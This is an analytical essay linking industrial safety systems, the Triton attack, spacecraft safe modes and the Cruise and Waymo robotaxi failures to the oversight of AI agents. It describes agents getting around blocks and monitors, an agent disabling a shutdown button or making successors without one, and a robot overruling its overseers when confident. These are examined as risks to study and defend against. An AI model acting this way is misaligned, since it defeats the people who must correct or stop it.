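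λτ/2 = 0.00438, or about 0.44 percent.

Now suppose that the plant has two such channels and that either can shut it down. The protection fails only if both have failed. If they fail independently, the probability at time *t* is (λ*t*)², and the average between tests is

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λ*t*)² d*t* = (λτ)²/3 = 0.0000256, or about 0.0026 percent.

Squaring 0.44 percent gives 0.0019 percent, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

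Two channels in the same plant are rarely independent. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, distinguishes failures caused by a sudden shock from those that develop under a shared stress such as heat, humidity or vibration. The usual model assigns a fraction β of each channel's failures to causes that disable both. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, accounts for these shared failures with a term based on βλτ/2, where λ is a channel's failure rate and τ is the time between tests. If λτ is 0.00876 and β is 5 percent, the shared term is 0.05 × 0.00438 = 0.000219. The other 95 percent of failures contribute (0.95 × 0.00876)²/3 = 0.000023. The probability that both channels fail when needed is therefore 0.000242, or about 0.024 percent.

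The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, each spanning a factor of ten, from level 1 (1 to 10 percent) to level 4 (0.001 to 0.01 percent). The table also includes two-out-of-three voting, for which NTNU gives the formula (λτ)².

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.44% | 2 |
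| Two channels, independent | 0.0026% | 4 |
| Two out of three, independent | 0.0077% | 4 |
| Two channels, 5 percent of failures shared | 0.024% | 3 |

A low probability of failure is not enough to qualify for a level, because the standard also has requirements for fault tolerance and design. When common causes account for 5 percent of failures (β), the pair is more than nine times as likely to fail as it would be without them, and they make up about 90 percent of the risk. Adding a third identical channel would only reduce the probability from 0.024 to 0.022 percent if the same 5 percent of failures disabled all three. Using different technology for the second channel, such as hardwired logic next to a programmable controller, could help much more.

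### What happened in 2017

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the use of Triton against the plant to June and August 2017. The intruders first got into the company's ordinary computer network, then moved from there to the safety system. Its logic solvers were Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which many industrial sites use. The US government attributes the attack to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

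A US indictment of one of the institute's employees alleges that the intruders designed Triton to make the plant run unsafely while it appeared to be running normally, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents* lists a release of toxic gas and an explosion as possible consequences.

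Neither happened. Bugs in Triton caused an anomaly, and several of the safety controllers detected it and put the plant into its safe state. The American and British governments both count two emergency shutdowns. According to Britain's sanctions notice, reprinted in the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022), the plant was out of action for more than a week and the intruders probably did not mean to stop it. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, a joint advisory by three US agencies, puts the shutdown at several days. People investigating why the plant had stopped discovered Triton and the intrusion.

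The controllers checked their own operation and stopped the plant in response to a problem that their designers probably had not foreseen, much as the heartbeat monitor on New Horizons caught a timing mistake. But the intruders' programming errors also helped the plant escape harm. Without those bugs, the controllers might have kept appearing healthy while unable to shut anything down. The case is good evidence that self-checks can catch clumsy tampering, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform against careful tampering.

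According to the FBI, the intruders broke into one of the plant's file servers again after August to find out how the staff had responded. The indictment alleges that in 2018 they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried but failed to break into their owner's computers. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller that June, but some sites were still using older versions almost four years later.

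The limit at which a shutdown valve closes is stored in a programmable computer, and a person with access to the computer can change it. Plants accept this because a safety system may last 15 to 30 years, and engineers need to update the limits as equipment and processes change. The FBI therefore advises plants to restrict access by keeping safety systems on isolated networks, sending their data out through one-way links, and locking the controllers in cabinets. It also advises them to keep track of the keys to the physical switch that allows a controller to be reprogrammed, and to sound an alarm whenever the switch is in the programming position.

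A key switch works well against a remote intruder because someone has to turn it by hand. It offers less protection if staff leave it in the programming position for convenience, which is why there is an alarm. A mechanical relief valve is safer from this kind of attack because it has no program to rewrite, but it protects only against excess pressure.

### Why a failure rate does not describe an opponent

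Lundteigen's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026) defines reliability in the standard way, as the ability to perform as required for a given time "under given conditions". The conditions include temperature, stress and ordinary human mistakes. A failure rate measured under those conditions is little help in predicting what happens when somebody changes them to cause a failure.

If a plant has a dangerous rise in pressure once every ten years, and its single protection channel fails on 0.44 percent of demands, the channel will miss one such rise about every 2,300 years on average. This figure holds only if the timing of the rises is unrelated to the condition of the channel. An attacker can disable the channel before raising the pressure, so that the protection will almost certainly fail. An attacker can also wait for maintenance, when staff may have switched off part of the protection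 to test it.

Redundancy loses value in the same way. An attack that works on one controller will usually work on an identical one, so β for that attack is close to 100 percent and the second channel adds almost no protection. A shared logic solver is acceptable when separate emergencies rarely coincide, but an intruder who controls it can disable every function that depends on it and then cause several emergencies at once.

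The probability of harm from an attack depends on how likely someone is to try and how likely they are to succeed. Neither can be estimated from records of stuck valves and drifting sensors, and both can change as soon as an opponent gains a new skill or a new reason to attack. No Starch Press' *The Spacecraft Hacker's Handbook* draws the same contrast between faults and attacks for spacecraft, describing deliberate threats as "strategic, targeted, and constantly evolving". JPL's 1995 practice does not require onboard protection to cover sabotage.

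The reliability calculation is still correct for the faults it covers. Valves stick whether or not anyone is attacking, and a plant that stopped testing them to spend more on computer security could become more dangerous. But the calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so owners also need a separate test for those. They can hire people to attack the safety system and see how far they get. A successful attack shows that a gap exists, while a failed one shows only that these people didn't find one in the time they had.

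### Safe mode as a target

A fallback can also help an attacker. The Aerospace Corporation's *Unauthorized Access During Safe-Mode* (2022), part of a US nonprofit's catalog of threats to spacecraft, warns that a spacecraft can be less protected in safe mode than in normal operation. Some spacecraft in safe mode accept a wider range of commands or check them less strictly. Controllers are also likely to be sending unusual commands and software changes to recover the spacecraft, which makes a hostile command harder to notice.

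Relaxed checks make sense against random faults. Controllers trying to save a tumbling probe want every command to get through, and the probe may be lost if it rejects their commands because its clock has reset. An adversary could exploit this by waiting for a safe mode, or by triggering one with false readings. The Aerospace Corporation therefore asks designers to consider, for every fault response, whether an adversary could cause it deliberately and gain from it. It also wants safe mode to keep authentication, the check that a command comes from someone authorized to send it.

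The corporation goes on to propose a separate "cyber-safe mode". Unlike an ordinary safe mode, it responds to signs of an attack and treats the normal software as suspect:

1. The spacecraft shuts down or isolates everything it does not need.
2. It switches to a protected copy of its software and settings that the normal flight software cannot alter.
3. It keeps authentication and encryption on.
4. It restores the damaged software, by itself or with help from the ground, and resumes as much of the mission as it can.

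Under an older version from the Aerospace Corporation, nobody should be able to modify the protected copy. The current text, from March 2026, allows updates through a separate approval process that always keeps a trusted version available. The change seems wise, because the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's safe mode would have stopped working if engineers had been unable to replace its expired tables. But attackers could also try to exploit any way of updating the protected copy.

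The Aerospace Corporation's *Not being able to recover from cyberattack* suggests, in a sample requirement, a five-minute limit for returning to normal operation after an attack. A satellite with a vital job may need to recover that fast. But a probe near Pluto would resume its mission hours before anyone on Earth knew of the attack, so nobody would have checked whether the restored software was sound. Cyber-safe mode also depends on detecting the attack, and the indictment alleges that Triton's designers meant the plant to look normal.

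Operators of AI agents could easily make the mistake of relaxing checks during a recovery. Engineers repairing an agent after an incident may give it broad permissions, turn off a monitor that keeps interrupting them, or let the agent help fix itself. The normal checks matter more than usual during a repair, because the agent's behavior is already in doubt.

### Finding gaps without malice

The Triton attackers wanted the safety system to fail, but an AI agent can get past a safeguard just because it is looking for a way to finish its task.

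Suppose a company asks an agent to produce a sales report but blocks it from reading the customer database. The agent tries the database, gets an error and looks for the same figures elsewhere. It finds a backup copy that the block doesn't cover and completes the report. It may have treated the error just as it would a missing file. Like the ruined garden in the strawberry example, getting around the block doesn't lower the plan's score unless the agent's objective accounts for it.

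The effect on a safeguard's reliability can be large. Suppose that an agent can come up with 1,000 harmful plans, all of which score higher than any harmless one, and that a monitor blocks 99.9 percent of harmful plans. Tested on one harmful plan chosen at random, the monitor fails one time in 1,000. But if the agent keeps trying, it needs only one plan to get through. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that at least one does is

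1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

The same monitor now fails almost two times in three. If it tripped instead of just blocking, the agent would stop after its first blocked plan and wait for a person. The agent would then get only one try, and the chance of failure would return to one in 1,000. This is a strong argument for connecting AI monitors to a safe mode. However, frequent false trips would be disruptive, and the safe mode would not help if the agent could predict what the monitor would miss without trying anything.

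An agent's speed adds to the problem. For safety functions in constant use, even the lowest level of IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. An agent that takes one action per second takes 3,600 an hour. If one action in a million is both dangerous and missed by the monitor, there are 0.0036 dangerous failures per hour, which is 360 times the limit.

It may also be impossible to put all the safety functions in a separate monitor. Lundteigen points out that some industries cannot separate control from safety. A railway's signaling system both directs the trains and keeps them apart, so the whole system has to meet the highest safety level. An AI agent poses a similar problem when only the agent has enough information to tell a harmful action from a useful one. Protection then depends partly on the agent's own behavior, and a neural network is much harder to verify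 than signaling logic.

### Does a trained system have to search?

The calculation with 1,000 plans describes an agent that tries every option its safeguards leave open. A trained AI system need not work that way, just as most employees who find a door locked don't try the windows, even when they badly need something inside. An agent built on a language model usually takes the kind of step its training made likely, without listing and scoring its options, and developers can train it to stop and report when a safeguard blocks it.

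Developers can also try to make respect for safeguards part of the objective. A plan that bypasses a safeguard then scores lower, so an agent that searches harder gets better at finding plans that respect the safeguards. On this view, the comparison with Triton is misleading because it treats the agent as an intruder, when training can make it help protect the plant.

This reply is right that capable agents don't automatically search for gaps. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, thought it was not yet clear whether current training methods would make AI systems resist shutdown, and suggested keeping other methods in reserve in case they did. But training is itself a kind of search. If developers reward an agent for finished tasks and don't notice that it finished some by going around a rule, they reinforce that behavior, and the agent can pick up the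 habit without reasoning about safeguards.

Developers therefore need to test the particular agent with a gap that would help it with its task. A test with a useless gap would reveal very little, just as TRW's simulation of the Lewis satellite revealed little about unequal thrusters because it left them out. Developers can add other layers of protection in case training fails, but these help only to the extent that they fail independently, and Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that several common alignment methods share most of their weaknesses.

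## Driverless cars: stopping as the fallback on a public road

A driverless car combines a trained system with a conventional fallback. It uses machine learning to recognize other road users and predict their movements, and it stops when it cannot continue safely. Unlike a chemical plant, which shuts down behind a fence, the car has to stop among people, who may be ahead of it, behind it or underneath it.

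The industry calls the stopped state a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, in which the standards body SAE International defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it means a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible. A car parked at the curb is in a minimal risk condition, and a car standing in the middle of a busy street might be too.

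SAE's level 4 is for cars that reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition of that condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not pause. SAE may soon replace the term with the weaker "mitigated risk condition".

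### Switching while recovery is still possible

Simplex is a design that lets engineers use a controller they cannot fully verify. A capable but unproven controller drives while a monitor watches it, and a simple, well-tested fallback controller takes over when the monitor detects danger. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) point out in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* that the safety guarantee then does not depend on how complex or opaque the main controller is. Engineers have to prove only that the monitor switches in time and that the fallback works from that point.

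Switching in time is harder than it sounds. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second, or 54 kilometers per hour, and its fallback is to brake in a straight line. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 meters per second every second. With speed *v*, delay δ and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*v*δ + *v*²/(2*a*) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 meters.

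The limit that matters is contact with an obstacle, but the monitor has to switch 30 meters before it.

| Distance to the obstacle when the monitor switches | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 30 meters | 0 (the car just stops) |
| 25 meters | 7.1 meters per second |
| 20 meters | 10 meters per second |
| 10 meters | 14.1 meters per second |

At this speed, the car covers five meters in a third of a second, and switching that late means it hits the obstacle at almost half its original speed. At 10 meters, the fallback controller has almost no effect, even though it works correctly.

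The boundary of the safe region also moves with conditions. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 52.5 meters to stop, and at 30 meters per second on a dry road it needs 105. A blocked view also shrinks the region. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a blocked view as a separate mode with stricter limits, since someone may step out from behind the obstruction. Their review finds that designers can often give formal guarantees against such physical hazards, but rely heavily on testing for situations that are unfamiliar or that depend on what a scene means.

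### Cruise: a fallback that started from the wrong scene

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

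Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two outside investigations that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 meters ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 8.3 meters per second, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
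| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 meters |

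According to the technical investigation, the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked 0.78 seconds before impact, so its emergency response came about half a second too late. The fallback then failed too. The car was stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, which was the right safe state, but it started moving again a twentieth of a second later.

The software had largely lost track of the pedestrian after the first collision. It braked because it detected something in the road, but it had no stable record that this was a person. The car's body then hid her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never classified them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. If the car had really been hit from the side and nobody had been nearby, pulling over might have been a sensible way to clear the road.

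A cruder monitor ended the dragging by responding to the slipping wheel, without identifying the cause. The heartbeat monitor on New Horizons responded to a stalled computer in much the same way. Without the wheel monitor, the car might have continued for up to 30 meters. But the monitor could respond only after the wheel slipped, when the pedestrian was already under the moving car.

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and updated the software so that the car would have stayed put in this collision. Koopman recommends a more general rule that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be under the car, and considers a short wait for remote staff worth the disruption. This rule is safer than a better classifier alone, because it still protects people when the classifier is wrong. Stopped cars can block traffic,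 though, and Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed designers toward clearing the road quickly.

The remote staff could see the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team took about six hours to establish it. According to Cruise's own summary of the legal investigation, the company played or tried to play the full video when it met regulators that day, but did not point out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Having people in the loop did little to help the pedestrian, because the car did not wait for them, or the regulators, because the information did not reach them.

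Cruise estimated that the same flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, one car would take at least 200 years to drive that far, but 950 cars would cover 47.5 million miles a year. For that fleet, the estimate would imply between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

### Waymo: one reasonable stop, many times over

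Cruise's car moved when it should have waited. Two years later, cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, waited when they should have moved.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopping abruptly at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

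Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car might also ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff advise the car on the safest action but do not drive it. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now changing them to suit its current scale.

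Every car's fallback relied on the same remote staff. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people each take two minutes to answer a request, so together they answer ten a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours at unrelated times, they send about three requests a minute, and most get a quick answer. If a power cut makes half of the cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 50 minutes. No car has malfunctioned, and testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

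ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo cautioned in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars also got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one that had cut the power.

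Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests for remote help in the order they arrive may not clear the blockage, because the car whose request came first may be unable to move until another car does. So someone has to manage the fleet as a whole. Smith also raised the possibility of a power cut that takes down wireless networks and leaves the cars without remote help.

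As a fallback for the whole fleet, Waymo eventually paused service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue because cars send fewer requests for human confirmation, but they must then be right more often without it.

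### Later incidents

*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars ran out of charge on July 4, 2026, and blocked traffic in San Francisco. A stopped robotaxi still needs power to get out of the way, just as the reactors at Fukushima still needed power after shutdown. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused service in the city on November 18 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams.

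California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. In one, three cars drove into an active construction closure. In the other, a car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction incident. It restricted freeway driving in its other markets, then recalled its software over its handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

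The freeway incidents show a different weakness from the stops in December. Nothing triggered the fallback, so the cars kept driving where people had tried to stop or slow them. Software can easily detect a row of cones or a line of police cars as objects, but it also has to recognize what they mean. Zheng and colleagues find that designers have tests for this recognition but no guarantees.

### Fallback controllers for language-model agents

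Most safeguards for agents built on language models block a proposed action if it looks dangerous. This is like a driverless car stopping in its lane, but several research groups have proposed safeguards closer to Simplex.

The most developed proposal is in Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*. It starts from a margin ℓ(*s*), which measures how far a situation *s* is from failure. For a car, the margin could be the distance to an obstacle, and for a shopping agent it could be the money left in the budget. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from then on:

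*V* = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(*s*)].

If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. In the braking example, where the car can only brake in a straight line, *V* is the distance to the obstacle minus 30 meters. At 25 meters, the margin is still 25 but *V* is −5. A monitor that checks only whether the next action causes a crash will not detect the danger until after the crash has become unavoidable.

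Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate this value and choose recovery actions. In a simulated driving task, where the model received only a written description of the scene, its recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs and failed in 19 percent. A policy trained on another language model's judgments of single actions succeeded in 44 percent.

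Another monitor in the tests looked one step ahead and could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it ordered a stop, whereas a real car at speed would still be moving. Pairing this monitor with a recovery policy brought little improvement, even when that policy drove well by itself, because the monitor handed over control too late. ReGuard did better because it learned the monitor and the recovery policy together. The same copy of ReGuard also protected larger models without access to their weights, so one tested safeguard could serve several agents.

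ReGuard's main weakness is in judging whether the car can still recover, which is the judgment Simplex depends on most. Its monitor flagged only 56 percent of the actions that would have put the car beyond the reach of ReGuard's own recovery policy. The method also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably and a definition of harm that stays fixed. Few real tasks have a definition as simple as the one in its shopping task, where the cart had to stay under $50. ReGuard succeeded in that task from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

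Yu and colleagues propose a layer that compares what an agent says it will do with what it does, tracks the state of the task, and ends the run when necessary. In their tests, one agent called deleting a patient's record unethical and illegal, then wrote code to delete it. When they replayed recorded failures, the layer caught the violations they had observed and raised no false alarms on harmless runs. But they tested only four tasks, on models that are now well behind the best, and known failures are easier to catch than new ones. The layer is mainly a monitor, and its last resort is still to stop. Yu and colleagues call adapting such safety designs to language models an open question.

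A third design has been used outside the laboratory. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati used an observer that can reject a model's reply, request another or redirect the conversation (*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, 2026). They applied it to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. They offer no absolute guarantee, because the observer cannot determine the state of a conversation with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into rules.

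### What a certified fallback would need

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot design that shows what is missing. A learned model ranks possible actions, but it cannot permit any action that a fixed set of physical rules forbids. If the rules forbid every option, the robot first tries a braking maneuver that engineers have verified in advance for every state in its operating range. After that, it can back up, look for a new plan or call a person.

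This gives the robot a certified operating region and a proven fallback action. But the proof assumes that the robot's physical model is cautious and that its sensors are as reliable as specified. It also excludes sensor blind spots and obstacles that are not rigid, and the pedestrian under the Cruise car was in a blind spot and was not rigid.

Language-model agents do not yet have either part in general. Consider an agent that is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It can fall back on the old database until it deletes the old copy or customers start placing orders in the new system. A monitor has no equivalent of the stopping-distance formula for calculating how close that point is. Stopping halfway may be the worst choice, since it could leave customer records split between the two databases.

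Designers can do better when the task is narrow. Many databases let a program group its changes so that all of them take effect or none do. Canceling the group is a well-tested fallback that works at any point before the program commits the changes. The certified region ends at the commit, or earlier if the agent sends an email or makes a payment first. An agent restricted to such reversible steps could have a real Simplex design today, but it couldn't do much of the work that people want agents to do.

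Simplex also assumes that the main controller does not search for gaps in the monitor. A car's driving software does not do this, but a capable agent might, and ReGuard's optimistic assumptions about recovery would leave many gaps for it to find.

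## The shutdown button: would a goal-directed agent keep it?

A goal-directed agent might disable a safeguard rather than look for gaps in it. Researchers study this possibility with a thought experiment in which people can stop an agent by pressing a shutdown button, but the agent can disable the button first.

The button stands for any way of stopping an AI system and is about the simplest safe mode imaginable. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) chose it because it makes the problem small enough to analyze mathematically. They stressed that they did not expect engineers to attach literal buttons to real agents.

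### What a stop costs the agent

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and that being stopped first is worth 0. There is a 20 percent chance that people will press the button. The agent can disable it at a cost of 1, perhaps in lost time. Its two options have these expected utilities:

- Keep the button: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button only because being stopped would prevent it from finishing its task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent's calculation doesn't include fear of death or hostility to people.

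The agent would keep the button if disabling it meant losing more than 2 in value, so locks and guards help. But the same locks are less likely to be enough as the task becomes more valuable. If finishing were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would give up as much as 200 to remove the same 20 percent risk of shutdown.

Designers could also make a stop worth something to the agent. If it is worth *s*, keeping the button yields 8 + 0.2*s*, which is more than 9 once *s* is above 5. However, a large *s* gives the agent a reason to cause a stop. Suppose the agent can also get the button pressed, for example by alarming the people in charge, and that doing so reduces what it gains by 1. Causing a stop then yields *s* − 1, and is the best option once *s* is above 11.25. An agent that cannot reach its own button might then do something harmful so that people will press it.

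A reward between 5 and 11.25 avoids both problems, but only while interfering loses the agent 1 unit of utility. If it loses only 0.1, the range narrows to 9.5 to 10.125. Soares and colleagues prove the general result and note that the reward has to be more exact as the agent loses less by manipulation. More capable agents will presumably lose less, so designers would have less room for error with them.

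### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. For the shutdown button, they set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when people press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make people press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
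5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Spacecraft engineers only have to worry about the first, because a probe has no incentives and builds no successors.

Soares and colleagues expect that it would not work to add penalties to the agent's goal for deceiving people, blocking the button or building other agents that lack a button. They reason that the agent would still gain from getting around its makers, so it would look for methods that the penalties do not quite cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such methods.

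### Compensation for being stopped

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

Soares and colleagues developed this idea by combining two utility functions. The first, *U*ₙ, represents the agent's normal goal, and the second, *U*ₛ, rewards a proper shutdown. The combined function is

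*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button,

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f* if somebody does.

The compensation *f* makes up the expected difference between the two cases:

*f* = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed].

In the example, the normal goal is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 0, so *f* is 10. Keeping the button now yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, while disabling it still yields 9, so the agent keeps the button. It also has no reason to cause a press, since that would gain it nothing.

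A fixed bonus of 10 would stop working if the agent's prospects changed. If the agent won a lottery, for instance, continuing would become worth more than stopping. The compensation avoids this because it depends on what the agent has done and what it can expect as a result. Once the button is pressed, the agent can no longer change the compensation, so it does what *U*ₛ rewards, which is shutting down.

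Problems start when the agent builds something, such as a successor to finish the task. Suppose that giving the successor a working shutdown button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and that *U*ₛ assigns −1,000 to a successor that keeps running after people press the button.

| Successor | Value if nobody presses | *U*ₛ if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
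| With a button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Without a button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the button out, because 10 is more than 9.9 whether or not anyone presses it. The penalty makes no difference, because the compensation grows to cancel it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent does this however small the saving and however large the penalty. The same applies when the agent rewrites its own code or writes software for heavy machinery on a building site.

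The fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly as its normal goal requires until somebody presses the button will put no resources into preparing for the press. The paper notes that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but leads the agent to act as if it held false beliefs and to accept bad gambles.

Compensation also gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and compensation raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore values building the arm twice as much as watching, although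 the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent without an arm might plan to do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button.

Even a perfect compensation formula would need a definition of shutdown. An agent running on one computer can save its state and turn off the power. But if it is controlling cranes, stopping them all at once could endanger the people below, and part of the agent might have to keep running for days to make a half-finished building safe. As at Fukushima, somebody has to work out what must keep running after shutdown.

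### Deferring to a person who knows better

Compensation makes the agent indifferent to being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason it might want people to be able to stop it. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is, so the person's decision to press the switch is useful evidence.

The robot has a plan that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. It has three options:

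- Act without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose the plan and leave the off switch working: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

In the third case, the robot defers because a person who always judges correctly will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

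Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. At 0.5, the person's decision is no better than a coin flip, and deferring is worth 1.

The choice also depends on the robot's confidence. If the plan is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong about the plan than the robot is.

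| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is certain of its plan has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach this conclusion with a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They accept that ignoring a person is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

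The same logic is dangerous when the robot is confident and mistaken. SOHO's controllers switched off the one monitor that was right, and a well-informed AI would have done better to overrule them. But an AI with a bad model of what people want could be just as confident, and it couldn't tell from its own calculation that it was wrong. People most need the off switch in that situation, but the robot's confidence gives it little reason to let them use it.

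Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that asking a human has no downside. If each request lowered the payoff by more than 4, the robot in the example would act without asking, even if the human were a perfect judge. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut shows that asking can cause significant delays.

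The most serious objection is that the model makes the person's choice the robot's only source of information about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility* had raised a deeper version of this problem the year before. An AI told to maximize people's inner satisfaction may be unsure whether stimulants or opiates work better, and still resist people who try to stop it from drugging anyone. As in the dopamine scenario, their protests change its beliefs but not its goal.

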